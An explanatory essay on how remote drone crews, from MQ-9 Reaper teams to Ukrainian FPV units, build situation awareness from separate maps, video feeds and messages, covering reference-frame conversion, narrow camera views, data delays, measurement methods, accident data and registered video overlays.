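# Situation awareness in remotely piloted drone operations: combining maps, video and other data from separate screens

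## What a drone crew sees and what situation awareness means

Situation awareness means knowing what is in a changing scene, what it means and what will probably happen next. A drone crew gets all of this knowledge through equipment. They work from a ground control station, which may be a room, a trailer or just a laptop, and learn about the aircraft and the ground beneath it from maps, camera footage, instruments, typed messages and voices. This information is usually spread across several screens, and the crew has to combine it without being able to check it by looking out of a window.

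Many people now do this work. Rabe and Hansman (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Cognitive Reference Frames on Unmanned Aircraft Operations*, report that the US Air Force's Predator and Reaper drones took 15 years to fly their first million hours and had flown three million by 2014. Much smaller drones are now in use too. Ukraine will build seven million drones in 2026, according to Matlack and Gill (2026), in *Teaching the humans in the loop*, and three of the organisations that train its operators have taught more than 250,000 people since 2022.

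### The crew of a large drone

The U.S. Air Force's January 2025 fact sheet, *MQ-9 Reaper*, lists a remote crew of two for this 11-metre surveillance and strike aircraft. The pilot flies it and commands the mission. The sensor operator points the cameras and other sensors, interprets what they show and guides the weapons.

Air Combat Command's *MICs provide vital support to Predator, Reaper mission* describes a third crew member, the mission intelligence coordinator, who works alongside the pilot and the camera operator. The coordinator deals with ground troops, command centres and airspace controllers, collects information on targets, and makes sure that the other two understand the plan.

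A drone flight also involves people at other sites. In *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities*, Clausen writes that a crew near the area of operations launches the aircraft over a direct radio link. It then hands control by satellite to a crew in the United States, who hand it back for landing. Crews change shifts during the flight, so people regularly take over without having watched the earlier hours. Imagery analysts at another site watch the same live video. Clausen writes that they can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun, but the article is Air Force publicity and gives no test results.

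The sensor operator is the hardest of these people to do without, because somebody has to interpret each video continuously. The Air Force has bought a station from which one pilot can control four aircraft, but Rabe and Hansman point out that it still needs four sensor operators.

### Four displays, and messages from outside

Rabe and Hansman describe the control station of the MQ-1B Predator, an older relative of the Reaper. The pilot sits on the left and the sensor operator on the right, each with a control stick. Together they use four kinds of display. Suppose they have to watch the northeast basketball hoop at a sports ground, which is Rabe and Hansman's example of a target description.

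The mission display shows the task in words and compass directions. The pilot plans a route on the navigation display, a map with north at the top; a simple circle around the target is often enough. The pilot flies the circle using the aircraft display, which shows a forward view as if from a cockpit, with a horizon line that tilts when the aircraft banks. The sensor operator watches the camera's video on the sensor display. Both keep glancing up at the map, the pilot to stay on the route and the sensor operator to foresee how the view will change and to ask for a better angle. Because the top of the video points wherever the camera is looking, the scene turns on the screen as the aircraft circles, and the crew has to keep converting directions between the video and the map.

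The video is also limited because a camera zoomed in far enough to show what a person is carrying shows very little else. A crew can watch a doorway in fine detail and have no idea that a car is coming up the street. This is the soda-straw view, and Hobbs uses the same image for a drone camera's restricted field of view in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a NASA review of human factors in remote flying.

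Other people supply part of what the camera leaves out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rise of the Reaper* describes a pilot's seat with a keyboard in front of it and several screens for text chat with different levels of command. The pilot also has voice and text contact with troops on the ground. Military headquarters often maintain a common operational picture, a shared map showing the known positions of friendly forces, enemies and other objects. A vehicle that nobody has reported does not appear on it.

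Everything on these screens is also slightly old. Hobbs estimates that a command sent through a nearby ground antenna takes around 100 milliseconds to reach the aircraft, mostly because of signal processing, and evidence of its effect takes about as long to return. By satellite, the round trip can take a second or more. Even delays of less than 100 milliseconds can make it harder to follow a moving mark with a control, so virtually all such aircraft have some automation, and the pilot's job is mostly to supervise it. Speech is delayed too, because the pilot's words to air traffic control normally travel up the same link to the aircraft, whose radio rebroadcasts them. In one of the focus groups that Hobbs draws on, a pilot described waiting for a pause in busy airspace, pressing the button and finding that "the gap is gone and we step on other aircraft".

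If the link fails completely, the aircraft continues with its last command and, after a set interval, begins a programmed procedure such as climbing or flying to a chosen point. The pilot therefore needs to know, throughout the flight, what the aircraft would do if the link failed. One crew in Hobbs's material had not kept that procedure up to date. For part of the flight, a lost link would have sent the aircraft into terrain on its way to the next waypoint. The link held, and the mistake was discovered during the handover to the next crew.

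### What a pilot on board has

A pilot in a cockpit can hear hail, smell a fire, feel turbulence and watch ice form on the windshield. *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, a NASA paper on control-station software by Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, describes how pilots use the view outside and the sense of motion to confirm what their instruments show. A remote operator has only the aircraft's data and camera feeds, which are prone to delays and dropouts, and so has no independent way to check them.

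Hobbs describes a drone whose throttle stuck and which failed to level off at the altitude its pilot had commanded. The pilot was reading digital gauges over a delayed link and could not tell that the aircraft was still climbing until it had gone 300 feet too high. The pilot remarked that in a crewed aircraft, you can feel it level off. Another remote pilot apparently did not know that the aircraft was upside down shortly before it crashed.

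In 2015 the Air Force lost Reapers at a rate of 4.0 per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 0.41 for its crewed aircraft. Hobbs attributes the drones' higher accident rate partly to uncertified components and a lack of backup systems, and partly to designers' neglect of human factors. The accident figures are consistent with the crews' missing senses contributing to accidents, but they are not enough to prove this or to work out how much the missing senses contribute.

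### Small drones: goggles, tablets and a navigator

A small drone can be flown without most of the station described so far. Its operator may work from one laptop or tablet, with a map and the aircraft's data on a single screen. Some operators still need a separate display. Those who tried out NASA's MPATH software, for example, also had to watch simulated air traffic on another screen.

The war in Ukraine has made first-person-view (FPV) drones common. Their pilots wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes FPV pilots working close to the front with a headset, goggles and a tablet, using data from reconnaissance drones and help from a navigator. The goggles give pilots a stronger sense of being in the aircraft than any Predator display, but they also block the view of every other screen.

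For that reason, the navigator is very important. RSI Europe, a drone manufacturer, says the pilot does not need to maintain situation awareness at all, because other team members do. In its account, the navigator watches the FPV video on a separate screen, often has a second feed from a reconnaissance drone, talks to the command post, and guides the pilot with phrases such as "behind the building". The pilot may never see the target directly. *FPV crew navigator*, a recruitment notice from Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, lists similar duties: studying terrain and routes, sharing navigation data, identifying targets and adjusting the crew's actions during the flight. The navigator thus does work that a Reaper crew divides between the sensor operator and the intelligence coordinator.

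An FPV drone's video ends on impact, so the team also relies on the second feed to learn what the drone did. The Kyiv Independent describes one crew waiting for the reconnaissance video, which ran a few seconds late, to see whether their drone had exploded. It had not, and they called for another. The BBC's *Ukraine thrown into war's bleak future as drones open new battlefront* followed a similar team, and a surveillance drone overhead recorded a hit on an armoured vehicle. Further from the front, the duty officer in Michigan Public's *Inside a secret Ukrainian drone command post* (2024) watched 16 to 18 such feeds and helped the pilots.

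The Cove, an Australian Army professional site, gives a bleaker account, in which the FPV pilot finds the target, decides to strike and delivers the weapon without a second trained person watching. The two accounts are compatible if one describes a full team and the other a smaller or rushed one. RSI Europe concedes that smaller teams make more errors. The Cove reports that some Ukrainian units do have an officer authorise each strike, but that the practice breaks down under time pressure.

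### Three levels of awareness

The most widely used definition of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with complex systems. It has three levels: perceiving the elements of a scene, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018, *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments*).

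Suppose a Reaper crew is watching a road ahead of a friendly patrol. At the level of perception, the sensor operator sees a white pickup stop by a wall and two men climb out, a chat message gives the patrol's position, and the map shows the aircraft's circular flight path. Comprehension means connecting these facts to understand that the patrol is on the same road, two kilometres short of the pickup, and that the wall hides the men from anyone approaching. Projection means predicting that the patrol, at 12 kilometres an hour, will reach the pickup in ten minutes, and that well before then the aircraft's turn will put a building between the camera and the men.

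A crew can get one level right and still fail at the next. Someone may read each of the three facts on the screens without anyone realizing that the patrol and the pickup are on the same road.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a model by Hooey and colleagues for scoring partial awareness. Each relevant item scores 0 if the operator has missed it, 0.5 if the operator has detected it and 1 if the operator has understood it. The researcher weights the scores by the items' importance, adds them up and divides by the highest possible total. If the pickup, the patrol, the wall and the building have equal weight, a crew that has understood the pickup, detected the patrol and the wall, and missed the building scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or 0.5. The scale doesn't measure projection, which the crew in this example would need to warn the patrol in time.

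Researchers also disagree about whose awareness to measure. Endsley's model places it in one person's head, while Neville Stanton and colleagues treat it as a property of the whole system of people and equipment. Each member of that system holds different information, which has to reach the member who needs it in time. If the coordinator knows where the patrol is and the sensor operator does not, the sensor operator lacks awareness in Endsley's view, but Stanton would see a problem only if the coordinator didn't pass the location on in time. Nguyen and colleagues find neither kind of model better for every problem.

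### How researchers measure it

The most useful measures for judging drone displays are awareness probes, self-ratings and performance on a task that requires situation awareness. Their results can differ for the same crew.

An awareness probe is a factual question put to an operator during a task. In the best-known version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the researcher freezes a simulation at a random moment, blanks the screens and asks questions such as where the patrol is or what will block the camera next. The researcher then checks the answers against the true state of the simulation. This is the most direct of the three measures, but it may test memory more than awareness. An operator who knows which screen shows the patrol's position has little reason to memorise it, and loses marks when that screen is blank. Researchers can instead ask questions while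 the task continues and time the replies, but a question may prompt the operator to look at something they had been ignoring.

Self-ratings are easy to collect and do not interrupt the work, because operators score their own awareness afterwards. However, operators who missed something often do not know it, and those who did well tend to assume that they were well aware. The common Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) calculates a score as U − (D − S), where U is the operator's rating of their understanding, D is the demands of the situation, and S is the attention they had to give it. A score can therefore fall because the work felt harder, even if the operator knew just as much. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people scored lower on this scale when they monitored drones than when they monitored ground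 vehicles. Higher demand and lower understanding both contributed, so the drop in the total does not by itself measure how much less they knew.

Performance measures record results, such as how quickly a crew finds a target. These results matter most to the people who depend on the crew, but they are the least direct evidence of what the crew knew. An experienced operator can perform well out of habit despite a poor grasp of the scene, and a novice who understands the scene may still fumble the controls.

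Some studies therefore combine all three. *FleetScape* (2026), a test of a mixed-reality display for supervising groups of drones, used SAGAT probes, SART ratings and a count of work done per drone. As the fleet grew from five drones, answers about the state of the drones got worse at all three of Endsley's levels. Answers about mission progress improved in some cases and got worse in others, so a single overall score would have hidden the difference between the two kinds of question.

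### Four proposed remedies

People who think crews struggle to piece the scene together propose different remedies. Display designers want to line up, label or merge the views so that the crew has less converting to do between them. Advocates of data fusion want software to combine reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is where, before anyone looks at a screen. Researchers who study teams focus on who in the crew tells whom what, and when. Sceptics of the unified picture warn that a single display can hide gaps and errors that separate sources would have exposed.

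## Why separate views are hard to combine in the head

All four remedies address a problem that *FleetScape* also raises: separate windows make it difficult to keep a coherent picture of where everything is. The crew has to convert directions from one screen to another, work out where a narrow view fits in a wide landscape, move between screens without losing track, and allow for some of the information being older than the rest. A single mistake can leave the crew wrong about the scene even if they do most of this well.

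### Converting directions

Each display has its own reference frame, meaning the system of directions it uses. Because the map has north at the top and the video has the camera's heading there, taking a direction from the video to the map means adding an angle. For a camera that looks steeply down at the ground, the rule is:

map bearing = camera heading + angle on the screen

The bearing and the heading are measured clockwise from north, and the angle on the screen is measured clockwise from the top of the picture. If the total is 360 degrees or more, the operator subtracts 360.

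Suppose the aircraft is due north of its target, so the camera points south, at a heading of 180 degrees. A car moving to the right on the screen has a screen angle of 90 degrees, and 180 + 90 = 270, so the car is moving west. On this screen, south is at the top and west is on the right. If the aircraft were due south of the target, the camera would point north and the video would match the map without conversion.

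A half-turn is fairly easy to remember because every direction is reversed, but most other positions on the circle are harder. Suppose the aircraft has moved to the northeast of the target and the camera's heading is 235 degrees. A car heads for the lower left corner of the screen, at a screen angle of 225 degrees. Adding the two angles gives 460, or 100 after subtracting 360, so the car is driving slightly south of east. It moves left on the video but right on the map. The sensor operator also has to do the calculation in reverse. If a soldier reports a man running northeast, on a bearing of 45 degrees, the operator subtracts 235, adds 360 and gets 170, so the man should be running almost straight down the screen.

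Hardly anyone does this arithmetic during a flight. Rabe and Hansman describe two ways to find the answer by imagination instead. In mental rotation, the operator treats the picture as a flat object and turns it in the mind until north is at the top. In perspective-taking, the operator imagines being in the scene, facing the same way as the camera, and works out which way is east.

Either method takes time. In older laboratory studies, the time people took to judge whether a letter was the right way round or mirrored rose in proportion to how far it was rotated. In a drone simulator, Rabe and Hansman found that each degree of rotation between the video and the map added about 0.017 seconds to the time needed to find a target, or about three seconds for a half-turn. The delay depended on the image and shrank with practice, and the angle had no significant effect on the simpler task of naming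 the direction in which a mark was moving. Three seconds is therefore a rough guide that won't apply to every task. Rabe and Hansman also review research at Clemson University in which people judged directions faster when north, south, east or west was exactly at the top of the picture.

It isn't clear whether operators rely on mental rotation or perspective-taking. Rabe and Hansman gave 12 people two tests of each, then asked them to find a marked place in a rotated image. No test score had a correlation above about 0.2 with speed or accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match. Among 32 people in two later simulator experiments, those who did well on a test of rotating solid objects named directions faster, with a correlation of 0.47, but were no quicker at finding targets. Such a test would not be enough on its own to identify good sensor operators.

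Pilots also have to convert directions on the map into left and right as seen from the aircraft. Suppose an aircraft is flying south and its planned route lies to the right of its symbol on the map. The right of the map is east, which is to the left of a pilot facing south, so the pilot has to bank left. A pilot who copies the map will push the stick the wrong way. Overlaying the displays doesn't necessarily help. The Predator and the Reaper both draw the lines of the aircraft display over the camera's video, and Rabe and Hansman warn that a moving video scene can then make the pilot feel that the aircraft is turning.

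The camera's angle also keeps changing. An aircraft that completes a circle every six minutes turns its camera's heading by one degree a second, so an operator who checked the heading 30 seconds ago is now off by 30 degrees. In the video, a car on a straight road will appear to curve. *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)-Unmanned Ground Vehicle Teaming* (2008) gives some evidence that this affects performance. People steering a ground robot towards targets in a simulation performed better with aerial images that kept a fixed orientation than with images from a circling drone.

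#### Shallow camera angles

The rule for bearings becomes inaccurate when the camera looks at the ground from a shallow angle, because distances along the line of sight then look shorter than distances across it. At 30 degrees below the horizontal, they look half as long. A car that appears to move up and to the right at 45 degrees on the screen is actually moving about 27 degrees to the right of the camera's heading, so an operator who uses the rule will be wrong by about 18 degrees.

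People don't fully correct for this kind of distortion. *Orientation Perception in Real and Virtual Environments* reports four experiments on judging directions. Researchers already knew that errors on flat perspective displays rise and fall in a regular pattern as the direction changes. The same pattern appeared in virtual reality and in a real setting, so a more immersive display would probably not remove it.

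Hickox (1997) proposed a more exact account of why tilted views are hard to match with maps, in which the time a navigator needs depends on the difference between the sines of the two viewing angles. An ordinary map counts as a view from 90 degrees, straight overhead. Tilting the view from 90 to 60 degrees changes the sine by only 0.13, while the same tilt from 30 degrees to the horizontal changes it by 0.5. If Hickox is right, a small change in a camera's angle matters far more when the drone is low and distant than when it is almost overhead. Crews still have little firm guidance on this. *Camera Angle and Terrain Homogeneity in WiSAR Visual Search* (2026), a paper on wilderness search and rescue, describes a gap in knowledge about how camera angles affect the people who search the images.

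#### Telling someone else which way to look

Directions become harder still when the crew has to pass them to someone else. Weisberg and Chatterjee (2020) distinguish relative directions, such as "to my left", from absolute ones, such as "to the north". Suppose the aircraft is north of a house and the sensor operator sees a gunman to the right of it, which is the west side. A soldier south of the house, facing it, has west on the left. If the operator says "right of the house", the soldier will watch the wrong side. Saying "west" avoids this, but the operator first has to convert right to west.

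The person on the ground also has a different view. In an experiment described by North Carolina State University (2017), Stephen Cauffman and Douglas Gillan showed people pairs of pictures of a virtual city, some from the air and some from the ground. The second picture lacked one object, and participants had to judge where it had been. They were faster and more accurate when both pictures showed the same kind of view. WRAL TechWire reports that two aerial views gave the best results and that going from an aerial view to a ground view was hardest. An FPV pilot flying close to the ground has to make much the same switch when guided by a navigator watching overhead video. Live video and conversation may make the switch easier than it was with still pictures, but the experiment did not test that.

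### Placing a narrow view in a wide scene

Even if a crew has every direction right, it still needs to know which piece of ground it is looking at. The soda-straw view makes this difficult, and some geometry shows by how much. A camera with a 2-degree field of view, looking straight down from 5 kilometres, shows ground that is

2 × 5,000 m × tan(1°) ≈ 175 m

across. If the picture is square, it covers about 30,500 square metres. A square of land 2 kilometres on each side has an area of 4 million square metres, equal to about 131 such pictures. Whole pictures don't fit into it exactly, so a real search would need 12 rows of 12, or 144, and more if the operator wanted them to overlap.

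At five seconds per picture, one sweep takes 12 minutes. A car at 50 kilometres an hour crosses a single picture in less than 13 seconds and could drive 10 kilometres during the sweep. The crew never sees the whole square at once, so it has to build the scene from memory, using pictures taken at different times. A car that moves during the sweep can appear twice or not at all.

These figures are realistic. Lefebvre, Wright and colleagues (2008), in *Get-in-the-Zone (GITZ) Transition Display Format*, simulated a surveillance drone at 10,000 feet with its camera pointing 49 degrees below the horizontal and a field of view of 2.6 degrees, which they chose to match real missions. If the field of view is 2.6 degrees both horizontally and vertically, the picture covers ground about 180 metres wide and 240 metres deep. While circling, the drone could usefully view an area 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres)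 across, so one picture covers about 0.01 per cent of that area.

Zooming out gives more context but loses detail. If a high-definition picture 1,920 pixels wide shows 175 metres of ground, each pixel covers about 9 centimetres. If the same picture shows 2 kilometres, each pixel covers about a metre, and a person seen from above takes up only a pixel or two.

Operators usually work out where the close-up is by finding a landmark that appears in both views. Participants in one of Rabe and Hansman's experiments reported picking out features in a satellite image and looking for them in the video, rather than using the arrow that pointed north. This works well near an oddly shaped roof or a bend in a river, but in open desert there may be nothing to match. A symmetrical scene is worse, because the operator can find a convincing match that is wrong. A basketball court looks almost the same after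 a half-turn, so an operator who has it the wrong way round will see a hoop where they expect the northeast one and watch the southwest one instead.

The crew can lose its place whenever the camera moves. If the camera pans slowly along a road, the operator can follow the road and keep track of where the picture is. If it jumps to new coordinates, the operator has to look for landmarks again.

### Moving between displays

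Looking from the video to the map takes a fraction of a second, but the operator then has to work out what the map shows and what to do about it. The time this takes is the switching cost. Rabe and Hansman describe how performance keeps getting worse for a while after someone returns to a neglected task, because the person has to get their bearings before they can correct anything.

Operators lose more time reorienting themselves when they switch screens more often. If an operator needs one second to get oriented after every switch, switching every ten seconds takes up a tenth of their time, and switching every three seconds takes up a third. Staying longer on each screen reduces this loss, but more can happen on the other screens in the meantime, so no rate of switching avoids both problems.

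An operator looking at one screen has to remember anything important on the others, and people can hold only a handful of unrelated items in mind at once. Suppose a chat message describes a white pickup at the second house past the bridge. The sensor operator reads it and turns to the video, and then the pilot asks about the camera angle. After answering, the operator may remember the pickup and the bridge but not which house it was, and would have to look away from the video to read the message again.

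Looking away also makes changes easy to miss. A parked car that drives off attracts the operator's attention if they are watching, but an operator who is reading the chat at that moment will later see only empty road, and will notice the change only if they remember that a car was there. A symbol that jumps to a new place on the map causes the same problem.

#### Carrying over the wrong scene

Operators can also carry facts from one scene into another where they don't apply. Lefebvre and colleagues consider someone who switches from one drone's camera to another's, in a different place with a different task. The operator first needs time to take in the new scene, which they call "context acquisition", and may meanwhile still rely on facts from the old one. If friendly troops were south of the target on the first mission, the operator may go on assuming that they are south of the target on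 the second. Similarly, if the first camera pointed north, the operator may assume that the next one does too.

They think this matters because missions differ so much in pace. Drone controllers they interviewed described long, quiet watches over a fixed place and, less often, fast-changing jobs such as tracking a moving target or handling an emergency. An operator may have to switch from a quiet watch to an emergency with no time to clear the old scene from their mind. The argument is plausible, but the interviews and examples don't show how often operators make such mistakes.

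Tasks can interfere with each other in a person's hand movements as well as in their thinking. Rabe and Hansman cite evidence that people sometimes move the wrong control when two tasks call for control movements in the same direction. They also cite research in which similar controls made both tasks easier. Nobody had established whether similar controls help or hinder a person who has to both fly a drone and point its camera.

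#### Visual momentum

Some pairs of displays are much easier to move between than others. *Visual Momentum Redux* (2012) credits Woods with introducing the term "visual momentum" in 1984 for how well an interface helps people move between the different information searches their work requires. It describes how well one view prepares a person for the next. Lefebvre and colleagues trace the inspiration to film, where editors use techniques that help viewers keep their sense of place across a cut.

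Suppose the sensor operator is watching a bridge and glances at the map. If the map is centred on the bridge and marks the ground the camera is showing, the operator can carry on almost without a pause. If the map is centred ten kilometres away and shows the bridge as a small grey line, the operator has to search for it. The first pair of displays has high visual momentum and the second has low, although both may show the same information.

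*Visual Momentum Redux* applies the concept of visual momentum within a single screen as well as between screens. A crew with one large monitor could therefore still become disoriented when switching between its windows. Lefebvre and colleagues tried to raise visual momentum with an animated flight from one camera's view to the next.

A smooth transition can prepare an operator well for a close-up but make it harder to remember what lies outside it. Early versions of the *FleetScape* display automatically centred on the drone that the operator selected, then turned, zoomed in and followed it. This got the operator to the drone quickly, but pilots said it disrupted their awareness of the rest of the mission, so the designers replaced it with a gentler zoom.

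### Reconciling information of different ages

A crew can correctly match directions and places across its screens and still make mistakes because the screens show different moments. Suppose a truck is driving at 60 kilometres an hour, or 16.7 metres a second. The video is one second old when it reaches the crew, so the truck is about 17 metres ahead of where it appears. The map shows the truck's position from a report 30 seconds old, so the truck is 500 metres ahead of its symbol.

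If the operator points a camera with a 175-metre view at the symbol, the truck will be well outside the picture. The operator may see an empty road and decide that the report was wrong. If another truck is there, the operator may mistake it for the one in the report. If the operator finds the right truck, half a kilometre from the symbol, the crew may think there are two trucks. Any of these mistakes would be serious if the symbol marked a friendly vehicle.

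Knowing only the age of the report, the crew can work out how far the truck could have gone but not where it went. With a top speed of 60 kilometres an hour and no knowledge of its direction, it could be anywhere within 500 metres, which is an area of about 26 camera pictures. A road narrows this down. The crew can then move the symbol forward by the distance that the truck has probably covered:

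distance = speed × age of the report

This works only if the driver does what the crew expects. If the truck slowed to 30 kilometres an hour after the first ten seconds, it has gone only about 330 metres, and the corrected symbol is 170 metres too far ahead, almost the full width of the picture. If the road forks, the symbol may be on the wrong road.

For this reason the crew needs to know which positions are reports and which are estimates. Rabe and Hansman drew a line on the map to show where the aircraft would go in the next ten seconds, and they stress that the operator must be able to tell this estimate from the aircraft's actual position. The same caution applies to symbols for ground vehicles. Even if nobody has moved a symbol ahead to an estimated position, it shows only where the vehicle was at the last report.

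Different delays can also make events appear in the wrong order. Suppose two men leave a house, and an observer takes 40 seconds to type and send a message about it. Meanwhile, the crew sees on the video that the men have gone back inside. When the message arrives, it looks like the latest news, and the crew may conclude that the house is now empty. Both sources were accurate, but the crew needed to know when the observer saw the men leave, not just when the message arrived.

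### Accidents and the design of control stations

In the best-known early attempt to measure the human side of drone accidents, from 2005, Anthony Tvaryanas and colleagues classified the causes of 221 US military drone mishaps over ten years and found human factors in about 60 per cent of them. In the Air Force mishaps, operators' errors were associated with technological problems, a category that includes the design of controls and displays. This supports the idea that poorly designed control stations cause good crews to make mistakes, though an association in accident reports can't prove it.

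The method sorts the causes of each accident into levels, from the operator's actions back to the equipment, the supervision and the organisation. Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, explain that accidents tend to follow recurring patterns, so classifying enough of them should reveal those patterns. They analysed 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents from 1997 to 2005. The method depends on what investigators recorded, and they can find a worn part in the wreckage more easily than evidence that an operator was briefly confused about which way was north.

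Drones have become much safer since those years. Tvaryanas and Thompson put the Predator's losses at 14.2 aircraft per 100,000 flight hours over the five years to 2005. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day* reports that the Air Force's Predators, Reapers and Global Hawks together had 3.8 serious accidents per 100,000 hours in fiscal 2011. An Air Force safety engineer credited design changes to the aircraft and their systems. The 2011 figure covers more types of drone, so the two are not strictly comparable, but it also counts some accidents in which the aircraft survived, which raises it.

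More recent figures are mostly counts without the hours flown, so they don't show whether flying has become safer or more dangerous. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025) reports that the Reaper averaged 7.2 accidents a year in the most serious category, Class A, from fiscal 2015 to 2021, and that nearly 4.6 drones a year were total losses. Class A accidents destroy an aircraft, cost at least $2.5 million, or cause a death or permanent total disability. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) reports 87 Class A accidents in a decade across all Air Force drones, including nine in 2023, seven in 2024 and three in 2025 up to August.

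The accident figures also don't show how many accidents were related to displays. The Reaper in the Mediterranean crashed because its propeller came off, probably after a retaining ring wore out early, and rearranging the crew's screens would not have prevented it. Many mistakes about the scene on the ground never enter the figures, because a crew can follow the wrong pickup for an hour and still land the aircraft undamaged.

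## The case for redesigning the displays

A control station's computer already receives most of the numbers that a crew struggles to combine. The aircraft reports its position and heading, and the camera mount reports its angles. The computer can combine these angles almost instantly, and fatigue doesn't affect its accuracy during a night shift. Display designers therefore argue that the computer should do all of this geometry so that the crew can concentrate on what the people in the picture are doing.

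Two groups of researchers did much to develop this view. Gloria Calhoun, Mark Draper and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory studied the sensor operator's video display. Michael Goodrich and colleagues at Brigham Young University in Utah designed displays for search parties that use small drones and need one person to both fly the aircraft and watch the video.

Cooper and Goodrich, in *Integrating critical interface elements for intuitive single-display aviation control of UAVs*, argue that merging several pieces of information into one picture also shows the operator how they are related. An operator who sees a pickup on video and a patrol on a separate map has to work out where one is relative to the other. If the video is placed in its proper position on the map, the operator can see that the pickup is on the patrol's road. Making that connection is part of comprehension,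 the second of Endsley's three levels of awareness, so the designers hope to improve understanding as well as the speed of reading a screen.

The simplest remedy is reference-frame alignment, which rotates one display until its directions match another's. The more ambitious ones all depend on registration.

### How registration works

Registration means matching each point of an image to its true position on a map. To place one point from a video picture, the computer goes through these steps:

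1. It reads the aircraft's position and altitude.
2. It combines the aircraft's heading, pitch and roll with the angles of the camera mount to find where the centre of the picture is pointing.
3. It corrects for the distance between the chosen point and the centre. If the picture is 1,920 pixels and 2 degrees wide, a point 480 pixels to the right of the centre is about half a degree to the right.
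4. It projects a straight line, or ray, from the camera in that direction.
5. It follows the ray until it meets the terrain model, a stored record of the height of the ground.
6. It reads the map coordinate of the meeting point.

On flat ground, the last three steps come down to some trigonometry:

distance along the ground = height ÷ tan(look-down angle)

distance east = distance along the ground × sin(bearing)

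distance north = distance along the ground × cos(bearing)

If an aircraft is 2,500 metres above the ground and its camera points 30 degrees below the horizontal on a bearing of 235 degrees, the ray meets the ground 4,330 metres away, measured along the ground. The second and third formulas give −3,547 and −2,484, so the point is 3,547 metres west and 2,484 metres south of the aircraft. It is 5 kilometres from the camera in a straight line. If the ground is uneven, the computer tests successive points along the ray until it finds one below the surface of the terrain model.

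The computer can also use a bridge's coordinates to calculate where the bridge should appear in the video and draw a label there.

#### How far off a label can be

Small errors in the camera's angles matter a great deal at long range. If the camera is pointing half a degree to one side of where the computer thinks it is, a label 5 kilometres away is off by

5,000 m × tan(0.5°) ≈ 44 m

If the error is up or down, it is larger on the ground because the ray arrives at a slant. With a look-down angle of 30 degrees, it is

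43.6 m ÷ sin(30°) ≈ 87 m

At 60 degrees and the same range, the error would be about 50 metres, so labels are least reliable when the drone is low and far away. A picture 2 degrees wide shows about 175 metres of ground at this range, so a sideways error of 44 metres puts the label a quarter of the picture's width from its object. In a village, the label could be on the wrong house.

Errors in the terrain model have similar effects. Suppose the camera is pointed 30° below the horizontal at the top of a hill that is 50 metres higher than the model shows. The computer extends the line of sight past the hilltop to the modelled ground, so it places the point 50 ÷ tan(30°), or 87 metres, too far away. This is as large as the effect of a half-degree pointing error. If the model contains only bare ground, buildings cause the same kind of error, and a point on a roof 10 metres high is placed about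 17 metres beyond its true position.

Mismatched timing also causes errors. If the camera is turning at five degrees a second and the computer uses angles a tenth of a second older than the video, the error is again half a degree.

A serious objection to automatic labelling is that a misplaced label looks just as neat as a correct one. Operators who work out a direction in their heads usually know whether they were guessing, but they can't see from the word "school" printed over a building that it may belong to the building next door. The best reply is that the computer can estimate the likely error and draw that as well. In the example above, an error of up to half a degree in any direction would appear on the video as a circle one degree across, filling half the width of the picture. The circle would look untidy, but the operator would know to check which building is the school.

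### Labels on the live video

A synthetic overlay places computer-drawn labels or terrain on or around live video. It might outline the road a convoy will take or put a flag over a friendly position. Lefebvre and colleagues point out that an overlay can also show things no camera could film, such as the area within reach of an anti-aircraft weapon. It may also help when the video breaks up, provided the aircraft's position and camera angles still get through.

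Overlays could also help people in different places talk about the same spot. In the earlier example, a soldier south of a house looks the wrong way because the sensor operator, watching from the north, says "right of the house". With a shared overlay, the operator could mark the gunman on the video, and the computer would convert the mark to a map coordinate and draw it on the soldier's screen. Neither would have to convert left and right to east and west. The coordinate would still include the registration error, so the soldier might also need a description of the building.

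Calhoun, Draper and colleagues (2006), in *Simulation assessment of synthetic vision system concepts for UAV operations*, tested overlays in a detailed drone simulator. Participants turned and zoomed a camera to find targets and mark their positions for the system. The results suggested that the overlay improved awareness, reduced workload and helped participants mark targets faster.

The experimenters also varied how often the aircraft sent new position and angle data. Between updates, the video moves but the computer has only the old angles, so the labels drift away from their objects and then jump back. Some geometry shows how large the drift can be. Assume that the target is 5 kilometres away, the camera's line of sight is swinging by one degree a second, and the computer simply keeps the last angles it received:

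| Updates per second | Greatest drift in angle | Greatest drift at 5 km |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2° | 175 m |
| 2 | 0.5° | 44 m |
| 4 | 0.25° | 22 m |
| 24 | 0.04° | 4 m |

A label can drift by the full width of a 2-degree picture with one update every two seconds, but by at most an eighth of the width with four updates a second.

Fox, Abernathy and colleagues, in *Synthetic Vision Technology for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, report results for four tasks at 0.5 to 24 updates a second. Participants searched for landmarks all around a circling drone, designated several marked targets, traced a highlighted convoy route with the centre of the camera's view, and read text in the overlay. The overlay showed promise on all four tasks and at nearly all the rates. Above two to four updates a second, participants generally performed better and were more likely to find the labels useful. This is consistent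 with the geometry, because the labels start to stay near their objects at about that rate.

The article is a favourable summary by people with an interest in the idea. Two of its four authors, Draper and Calhoun, worked on the experiments, and a third, Michael Abernathy, worked for a company that makes this kind of software. The experiments were simulations, in which the computer can have exact data on the shape of the ground and the position of every target. A real overlay has to work with faulty terrain data and poorly measured camera angles, as well as slow updates.

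#### Too many labels

Every label covers some of the video, and a town may have hundreds of things worth labelling. Cooper and Goodrich accept that this is a problem, and argue that a display shouldn't try to show all the relevant information, because an operator who tries to consider too many minor factors will perform well below their best. In their own design, the controls drawn over the video stay partly transparent until the operator touches them.

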